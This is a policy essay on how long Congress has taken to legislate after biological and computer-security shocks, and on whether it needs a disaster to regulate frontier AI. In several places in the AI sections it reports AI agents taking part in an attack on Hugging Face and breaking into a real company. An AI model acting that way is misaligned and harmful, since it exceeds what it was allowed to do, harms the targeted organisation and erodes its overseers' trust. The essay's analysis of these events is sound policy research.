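In September and October 1984, followers of the Indian religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with *Salmonella*. They were testing a way to keep residents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill, but nobody died.

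Health officials at first thought that restaurant workers had spread the bacteria through poor hygiene. About a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides of serious crimes, investigators learned that the contamination was deliberate. Two of the aides pleaded guilty in 1986 under a federal law against tampering with consumer products, which Congress had passed in 1983 after someone poisoned painkillers in Chicago.

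After the Oregon attack, which had hundreds of victims, Congress passed no law comparable to those it passed after later biological attacks. Plausible reasons are that prosecutors already had a suitable offence to charge, nobody died, and the outbreak was long over by the time the public learned of the attack.

The president signed a biological weapons law in 1990, but Congress had passed it to implement the Biological Weapons Convention. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) describes it as the first US law with explicit criminal penalties for making or possessing a biological weapon. To convict someone, however, the government had to prove that the person's intentions were not peaceful.

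### Plague by mail order

That requirement became a problem in May 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the false statements he had made to get them. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

Two attacks in the spring of 1995 had already made terrorism a priority. On 20 March the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. On 19 April a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168.

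President Clinton signed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act on 24 April 1996, 13 months after the Tokyo attack and just under a year after Harris's order. Section 511 required the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate transfers of "select agents", a listed set of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The present select agent rules began with this section.

The government has given two accounts of what prompted the law. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* says Congress passed section 511 because of the mail-order case. An earlier version of the program's website (National Select Agent Registry, 2010) mentions only the Oklahoma City bombing. Both are probably right, since the bombing explains why Congress passed a large antiterrorism act, and Harris's order helps explain why the act included a section on pathogens. Senator Orrin Hatch had introduced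 the biological provisions as a separate bill before they became part of the larger one.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) moved quickly, proposing a rule in June 1996 and publishing the final version, *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), on 24 October, six months after the act. From 15 April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive a select agent had to register with CDC, which could inspect the facility first, according to *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances* in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac.

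The main gap was that registration depended on transfers. A laboratory that already had plague in its freezer did not have to register if it neither sent nor received any. Kellman (2001), a law review article on restricting access to pathogens, discussed the Harris case and then licences for possession. It appeared in the academic year before the anthrax letters.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Officials announced the first case on 4 October. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 22 people fell ill and five died, and decontaminating the affected offices cost more than $23 million.

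President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 22 days after the first anthrax case was confirmed, but the act was mainly a response to the attacks of 11 September and members were already working on it before that case. Section 817 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, such as research. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that someone intended to use the agent as a weapon. The section also barred certain people from having select agents, as the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program* summarises.

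A person with a legitimate purpose could still hold a select agent without telling the government. *HR 3160*, which the House passed in 2001, would have made knowingly possessing one without registration punishable by up to five years in prison. Congress closed the gap with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, signed on 12 June 2002, about eight months after the first anthrax case. The act required people who possessed select agents to register and follow federal safety and security standards. Notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress kept the 1996 transfer rules in force while agencies wrote new ones. The agencies issued interim rules quickly, but the health department's final rule took effect only in April 2005.

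The select agent system is best suited to keeping outsiders away from dangerous pathogens. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, had sent the letters. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, registration alone would not have stopped him, because he and his employer would have been registered. The 2002 act also did not require DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

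### Teenage hackers and *WarGames*

On 3 June 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s after their telephone area code, got into the network of the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York. BRG's *Nervous System* says they were mostly looking for computer games. The film *WarGames*, about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened in American cinemas the same day.

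President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the day after its release, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan's account in The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like the film's plot could really happen. A week later, the chairman told him that it could, according to The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?*

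In July 1983, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a bill to protect small businesses from computer crime (House Small Business Committee, 1983). *Attacks on computers*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, counted six computer-crime bills introduced in the House that year.

Senators had discussed federal computer-crime bills since 1977, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on a similar bill in September 1982, almost nine months before the film came out (House Judiciary Committee, 1984). People often credit the film with creating the law, but the film and the break-ins seem to have drawn attention to a proposal that had stalled.

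Reagan signed the first computer-crime law, part of a large crime bill, on 12 October 1984, 16 months after the Sloan-Kettering intrusion. According to the encyclopaedia article *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the committee that wrote the law said in its report that the hacking in the film *WarGames* was "a realistic representation" of what a personal computer could do. The law protected classified information, certain financial records and government computers, so it did not cover most private computers.

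The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, signed on 16 October 1986, 40 months after the intrusion, extended the law to fraud, malicious damage and trading in stolen passwords. According to the Congressional Record's index, the House and Senate settled the final text within four days at the beginning of October. Neither law required anyone to protect a computer, so a hospital that left its network open to intruders broke no federal computer-crime law in 1983 or in 1987.

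### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program, or worm, that spread across the early internet. It slowed or disabled several thousand machines, usually estimated at about a tenth of those connected. He said he had not meant to do damage, and a programming mistake made the worm spread much faster than he had planned.

The Defense Department's research agency responded within weeks by funding a response centre, now known as the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff collected reports of security problems and helped network operators deal with them, but the centre could not order anyone to fix them.

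Congress already had a criminal law in place, the 1986 act, and a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990. A judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. The case exposed a difficulty in applying the law to people who damage computers unintentionally, and Congress amended it in 1994 to cover some reckless damage. But Congress passed no statute requiring software companies or network operators to prevent another worm.

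The earlier law may have made a new one seem less urgent, as the tampering law may have done in Oregon. A response centre also made sense because the most obvious problem in 1988 was that experts in different places had trouble sharing what they knew while the worm was spreading.

### From required standards to voluntary sharing

By 2012 senators from both parties wanted to protect the computers that run power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. No single attack had prompted them. The first version of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 would have let the government set mandatory security standards for the most important systems. The US Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans opposed it as a burden on business. The sponsors made the standards voluntary, but on 2 August the Senate still voted 52–46 to end debate, short of the 60 votes needed. A second attempt to end debate failed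 in November.

President Obama then issued an executive order in February 2013 directing NIST to write a voluntary framework. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was much less demanding than the bill it had rejected. The act doesn't require companies to share information about cyber threats, but it allows them to share it with the government and one another and protects them from some lawsuits if they do.

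In a breach disclosed in June 2015, hackers took data on about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel agency. The breach helped build support for information-sharing legislation, but information sharing was at best a partial answer, because the agency had neglected basic security on its own systems.

The act imposes few obligations, but Congress has struggled to keep it in force. It had a ten-year limit and first expired on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it has lapsed twice since then and that its latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. Industry groups warned in July 2026 that another lapse would put the new Gold Eagle clearinghouse at risk. The House has voted to renew the act through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year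 Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, the Republican committee chairman Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its main fuel pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast, because criminals had locked some of the company's computers and demanded a ransom. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out.

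The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security and can issue emergency orders without the usual public consultation. Before the attack, it had relied on voluntary guidelines. On 27 May, 20 days after the attack, it ordered major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. A second order in July required specific protective measures.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law on 15 March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It requires companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law to Colonial Pipeline and to SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in December 2020, and adds that fear of Russian cyberattacks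 increased the urgency. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine three weeks before the signing.

The duty to report was still not in force in November 2026. The statute depends on a rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out the timetable. CISA had until March 2024 to propose the rule and then 18 months to finish it. It published the proposal in April 2024, roughly on time, but missed targets of October 2025, May 2026 and September 2026 for the final rule. It sent the final version for White House review on 1 October, and the review was still under way when MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) appeared in November. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule should take effect in early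 2027, almost six years after the attack.

The breadth of the rule explains much of the delay. By one estimate, it would cover about 316,000 organisations (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Companies complained about the cost, the unclear definitions and the overlap with reports they already had to make. TSA had far fewer companies to regulate and needed no new law.

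### The intervals compared

| Shock | First official response | Related federal statute | Time from shock to statute | What the law left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, Asilomar conference, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | None. 12 bills failed | No statute | No federal law covered private laboratories |
| 414s and *WarGames*, June 1983 | House hearing, July 1983 | Computer-crime laws of October 1984 and October 1986 | 16 months and 40 months | Any duty to secure computers |
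| Oregon salmonella attack, September 1984 | Investigation, then prosecutions under existing law | None comparable | No statute | Access to pathogens stayed unregulated |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Response centre, within weeks | None that regulated software or networks | No statute | Software security stayed unregulated |
| Tokyo sarin attack, March 1995, and Harris's plague order, May 1995 | Prosecution of Harris for fraud | Transfer rules in the act of April 1996 | 13 months and just under 12 | Possession without a transfer |
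| Anthrax letters, first case October 2001 | Criminal and medical investigation | USA PATRIOT Act, October 2001, and Bioterrorism Act, June 2002 | 22 days and 8 months | Screening of DNA orders |
| No single shock. Cybersecurity Act failed August 2012 | Executive order, February 2013 | Information-sharing law, December 2015 | 40 months from the failed vote | Required security standards |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | TSA order, 20 days later | Reporting law, March 2022 | 10 months | Required security standards |

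These intervals depend on the starting date chosen. The information-sharing law came 40 months after the Senate's first failed vote, but only about six months after the disclosure of the personnel agency breach. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA came three years after the shock if one dates it to the scientists' warning in 1973 instead of Asilomar.

### Why a list of successes would mislead

Tracing the main federal laws on biological and computer security back to the events that preceded them gives a list that includes the 414s, Harris's order, the anthrax letters and Colonial Pipeline. The median time from event to first statute is about 11 months, which could suggest that Congress reliably acts within about a year of a shock.

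That method leaves out any shock that led to no law. Congress passed a comparable statute after only four of seven shocks when recombinant DNA, the Oregon attack and the Morris worm are included. Counting the other three as endless waits raises the median to 16 months. The earlier median covers only cases where Congress acted, so it doesn't show how likely Congress is to act.

People at the time could not tell whether a shock would lead to a law. In 1977 Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation on recombinant DNA as "impending" and predicted that it would restrain all researchers. Anyone who had studied only bills that passed would probably have made the same prediction.

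The longer list also has a selection problem. Historians and journalists remember shocks that changed something, and a statute produces hearings and reports that make its cause easy to find. The list probably omits other serious incidents because no law followed them. Four out of seven is therefore likely too high an estimate of how often Congress acts. Even if these seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 18% to 90%.

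A study limited to shocks would also miss laws that no shock preceded, such as the biological weapons law of 1990. And when a law follows a shock, the shock may not have caused it. The 22 days between the anthrax shock and the PATRIOT Act are a poor measure of how fast Congress reacts to anthrax, because it was already responding to the September 11 attacks. The Bioterrorism Act came eight months after the anthrax shock, which is closer to the other intervals.

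The lack of a statute is not always a failure. The epidemics people feared from recombinant DNA never came, and NIH could relax its guidelines without an act of Congress. But after the Oregon attack, dangerous pathogens remained easy to order for more than a decade.

### What the laws did

The measures fall into four types, and some laws combine more than one.

| Type | Biology | Computers |
|---|---|---|
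| Punish misuse | Biological weapons law of 1990, USA PATRIOT Act | Laws of 1984 and 1986 |
| Restrict access | Acts of 1996 and 2002 | None |
| Obtain reports | Registration of possession under the 2002 act | Voluntary sharing from 2015, required reports under the 2022 act once its rule takes effect |
| Regulate design or working practices | NIH guidelines, safety standards for select agents | TSA orders for pipelines. Cybersecurity Act failed |

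Punishment is the easiest of these to enact. It needs no new agency, costs legitimate businesses very little and can take effect as soon as the president signs. It also suits shocks that expose a gap in criminal law. Prosecutors had to charge Harris with fraud, and two of the 414s pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. But a criminal law works mainly after the harm is done, and it can catch the wrong people. The Parallax notes that the 1986 act made most hacking a crime whatever the hacker's intentions, which has long worried researchers who look for security flaws to report them.

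Congress restricted access only in biology. A government can list dangerous pathogens, and in the 1990s a fairly small number of laboratories and suppliers held them. The 414s used home computers and telephone lines, which millions of people had for ordinary purposes, so there was nothing comparable to list.

Reporting rules are useful when officials don't know how common a problem is, but they take longer to work than their deadlines suggest. A company doesn't have to meet a 72-hour reporting deadline until an agency has defined which incidents and companies the rule covers. CDC finished its pathogen rule, which covered a short list of agents and a limited number of laboratories, six months after the 1996 act. CISA had to write a reporting rule for 16 sectors of the economy and had not finished it four and a half years after the 2022 act.

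Rules about design or working practices can prevent harm before any misuse occurs, but they cost businesses the most and so attract the strongest opposition. The Senate rejected even voluntary security standards in 2012. The clearest successes came from agencies that could act without new legislation. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and TSA already had emergency powers over pipelines. Congress eventually required safety standards for laboratories with select agents, but only by adding them to an existing system that controlled access.

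## What explains when lawmakers act, and does it fit AI?

Political scientists who study lawmaking mostly doubt that alarm alone produces laws. Lawmakers also need a workable proposal and enough votes. This view fits the record on AI fairly well so far. Three states passed laws without a catastrophe, while Congress had passed none by 4 December 2026, despite two alarming events that year.

### Three accounts of policy change

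John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the first account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking consists of three separate "streams": problems, where people argue about what is wrong; policies, where specialists work on proposals; and politics, where elections and public mood change what politicians want. A law becomes possible during a "policy window", often brief, when someone can bring the three together.

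Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that specialists may need to prepare solutions in advance, because attention often shifts before anyone can design one from scratch. Most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone uses them. On this account, an alarming event won't lead to a law if no acceptable bill is ready or if the people in power don't want one.

Thomas Birkland studies the events that open such windows, which he calls focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and becomes known to the public and officials at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that these events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not guarantee change. He expects a rush of competing explanations and proposals to follow, few of which get far. He looks for effects over the next two years,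 and concedes that nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until those effects appear. His account is therefore better at explaining past laws than at forecasting new ones.

The kind of harm also affects when lawmakers act. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, images of oil-covered wildlife angered people across the country, and oil companies avoided discussing the spill in Congress. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry talked about it readily and presented it as proof that its safety systems had worked.

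Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones take a longer view in their theory of punctuated equilibrium. Specialists and interest groups handle most issues out of public view, and policy changes little. If a single interest dominates, they call the arrangement a policy monopoly. Pressure can build for years before people start to see the issue differently, newcomers get involved and policy changes sharply. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) compare this to dropping grains of sand on a pile until they cause a landslide. Either a single "mighty blow" or a buildup of small events can set off a large change. The theory suggests that long delays will be followed by a larger change than the last event alone would explain, but it doesn't predict when that change will happen.

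It also gives the states an important role, since people who fail in Congress can try elsewhere. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, note that American welfare reform began in the states, and that the settlement with the tobacco industry grew out of theories developed by Mississippi's attorney general.

### The drug law of 1938

Many scholars say that new regulation follows tragedy. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to examine this "tragedy narrative", in which public anger over a disaster pushes elected officials to regulate.

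In 1937 an American company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and* (1995). The law did not then require companies to test a drug's toxicity before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths.

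The dates fit the tragedy narrative, but a Senate subcommittee had already held hearings on a new food and drug law in December 1933, almost four years before the deaths. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a book about the act, describes a five-year struggle between interest groups. In *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Ballentine (1981) explains that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but the bill had stalled. She concludes that the deaths "hastened" the bill's passage.

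The deaths still mattered a great deal. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter himself said that the tragedy did the most to bring about the requirement for approval before sale. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, lists reforms from early in Roosevelt's presidency, including food standards, factory inspections and control of advertising, but not safety tests before sale. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that the deaths changed what the law required as well as when it passed.

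The tragedy probably strengthened a bill that lawmakers were already close to agreeing on and helped get it passed. If it had happened in 1933, it might have led to a much weaker law or none at all.

### The AI record in days

| Starting point | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | California enacts SB 53, 29 September 2025 | 365 days |
| SB 53, 29 September 2025 | New York's final RAISE Act, 27 March 2026 | 179 days |
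| New York's final act, 27 March 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, July 2026 | At most 126 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Executive order on frontier models, 2 June 2026 | At most 62 days |
| OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, 21 July 2026 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July 2026 | 2 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | No federal statute by 4 December 2026 | 136 days so far |

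California and New York finished their laws before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so neither of the two big events of 2026 can explain them. Kingdon's account fits California best. Governor Newsom accepted that there was a problem when he vetoed SB 1047, an expert group then spent months on the policy, and the new bill avoided much of what he had objected to. New York and Illinois later copied most of California's text. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely, helps explain this.

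The response to Mythos was quick because it came as an executive order, which a president can issue without winning a vote in Congress. The order was also voluntary for developers, so it met less resistance than a binding rule would have. A study in Baumgartner and colleagues' volume found that how closely American policy follows public priorities depends largely on the number of institutional obstacles, which also helps explain why the executive order came first.

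The two-day gap in July is almost no evidence of how fast Congress can write a law, because the sponsors had drafted most of both bills before OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure gave them a good moment to introduce the bills, as Kingdon's account would predict for people with a proposal ready.

Congress has not passed a statute in the 136 days since OpenAI's disclosure, but that does not show it has failed to respond. Of the earlier biological and computer laws that followed a shock, only the USA PATRIOT Act took less time. At the median pace of about 11 months, a law prompted by the disclosure would pass in June 2027.

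Birkland's account fits the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack well. Members of Congress proposed testing, audits, kill switches, lawsuits and an outright ban, and AP found no consensus among them in December. The attack resembled Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez, because nobody died and there was little to film. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes a letter in which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that such incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. The same week, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

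A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia did more to move Congress, though on a different subject. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials thought a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a major Nvidia customer that was already accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that within five weeks, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

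The restrictions had three advantages over the frontier AI bills. Members had already written several versions, the leaders of both parties agreed on the aim, and the defence bill was due to pass anyway. Nobody was injured in the scandal, which suggests that how close lawmakers are to agreeing on a proposal can matter more than how frightening the event is.

### What voters want

Public opinion can't explain the timing, because it has hardly changed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters already wanted to slow AI development in July 2023, in a survey by a think-tank that favours caution. YouGov (2026) found in early May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an AP-NORC figure of 64% in September, after the Hugging Face attack. The pollsters asked different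 questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but there is no sign of a surge either.

In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But most people in both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

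The November elections gave some of this concern political power. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills or local land. The poll is good evidence that voters care about AI, but only weak evidence that they want any particular rule on weapons or hacking.

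Similarly, senators voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that, among other things, would protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. Even without a disaster, then, an AI-related measure can attract well over the 60 votes needed to end debate, at least when it affects household bills.

### The president, the companies and the committees

President Trump's opposition is probably the largest obstacle to a federal law. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted any regulation to start with the industry.

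Even after the elections, Democrats will need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and many more to override a veto.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and in September several AI executives publicly asked for government supervision. This makes it harder for opponents to claim that any rule would ruin the industry. But Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override some state rules, and preemption is the issue that divides the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Company support may therefore help a bill get started but make it harder to pass. Outside groups are also spending money. AP reports that one, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development.

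Committees are competing over who will write any law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

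A single committee could probably reconcile the competing bills faster. But Birkland describes Congress's former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one of the two bodies that dominated a closed system of nuclear policymaking. That system promoted nuclear power for years before outsiders broke it up. An AI committee that worked closely with the few leading companies could become a policy monopoly too, so Congress should leave other committees free to hold hearings and propose changes.

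### Does Congress need a disaster?

The case that Congress needs a crisis to act on AI rests on how little it has done so far. By December 2026, experts, AI companies and its own members had warned it of the risks, and AI agents had broken into a real company, but it had passed no legislation on frontier AI. Solender argues that cooperation between the parties now comes mostly from crises. He points to laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. These examples fit his argument only loosely, since neither crisis was mainly about the subjects of those laws.

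The state laws are the best evidence for the other reading, that warnings, state action and company support can be enough to pass a law. They show that American legislators will regulate frontier AI before anyone dies. But a state legislature can usually pass a bill by a simple majority, and Democrats controlled all three states. The 1938 drug law shows that a bill can come close to passing on warnings alone and still need a shock to get through.

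The president's opposition could also explain Congress's inaction, so the claim that Congress needs a disaster before it acts seems too strong. But warnings do not yet seem to be enough. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote the Republican senator John Kennedy as saying that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably until the new Congress. Kennedy instead planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrow bill requiring a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves.

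The Congress that opens in January 2027 will be a better test of whether lawmakers need a disaster before they act. If they do, Congress is likely to hold investigations and hearings and introduce many bills, but impose no serious duties on developers until an attack does great harm. If warnings can be enough, it is likely to pass at least a modest law by the time it ends in January 2029. That law would most likely require incident reporting and published safety plans, because the states have already tried them and some companies accept them.

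If Trump vetoed a law that both chambers had passed without a disaster, the veto would be especially informative, because warnings would have persuaded Congress but not the president. If an attack came first, nobody could be sure whether Congress would have acted without it.

Each of the three accounts suggests something different to watch for:

- **Kingdon:** Whether the sponsors agree on one text, above all on preemption. The elections have improved the politics in Congress, but a majority with six rival bills could still miss its chance.
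- **Birkland:** Whether another incident follows soon. His two-year period for the Hugging Face attack runs until July 2028, and Kingdon noticed that two plane crashes close together worried officials more than either would have alone.
- **Baumgartner and Jones:** Whether more states act. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a national one.

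The most likely result in 2027 is a narrow measure attached to a must-pass bill. A broad law such as the FRONTIER Act will probably not pass that year unless Trump changes his mind, either on his own or in response to a serious attack.

### Laws made in haste

A law passed in the weeks after a mass-casualty attack could easily address the wrong cause. Birkland notes that Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act before any commission had investigated the September 11 attacks, and that the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress mainly passed harsher penalties and money for school security, because these were within its powers and politically easy.

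An AI-assisted biological attack would leave similar room for argument. Investigators might need months to learn whether the attacker had used a public chatbot, a downloaded model or no AI at all. If Congress acted in the first two weeks, it might restrict chatbots and leave the attacker's DNA supplier free to keep selling without checks.

Supporters of early drafting reply that a prepared bill reduces this danger, since lawmakers can work out definitions and safeguards while they are calm. The drug law supports their argument, because its bills had been through public hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935. But much of the PATRIOT Act was also prepared in advance, and many of its provisions came from one side's wish list. So preparing a bill early is safer when its opponents have had a chance to find its faults.

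Congress could do much of that work on AI in early 2027. The FRONTIER Act's rules on court review and state law still need fixing, and Congress might enact them as written if it is in a hurry.

Members could also improve the fact-finding after an attack. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. The caucus has no stated power to demand evidence. A law passed after an attack should therefore also order a full inquiry with that power and require Congress to vote on changes once the inquiry reports. A required vote would be safer than an automatic expiry date, which has let the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats lapse more than once.
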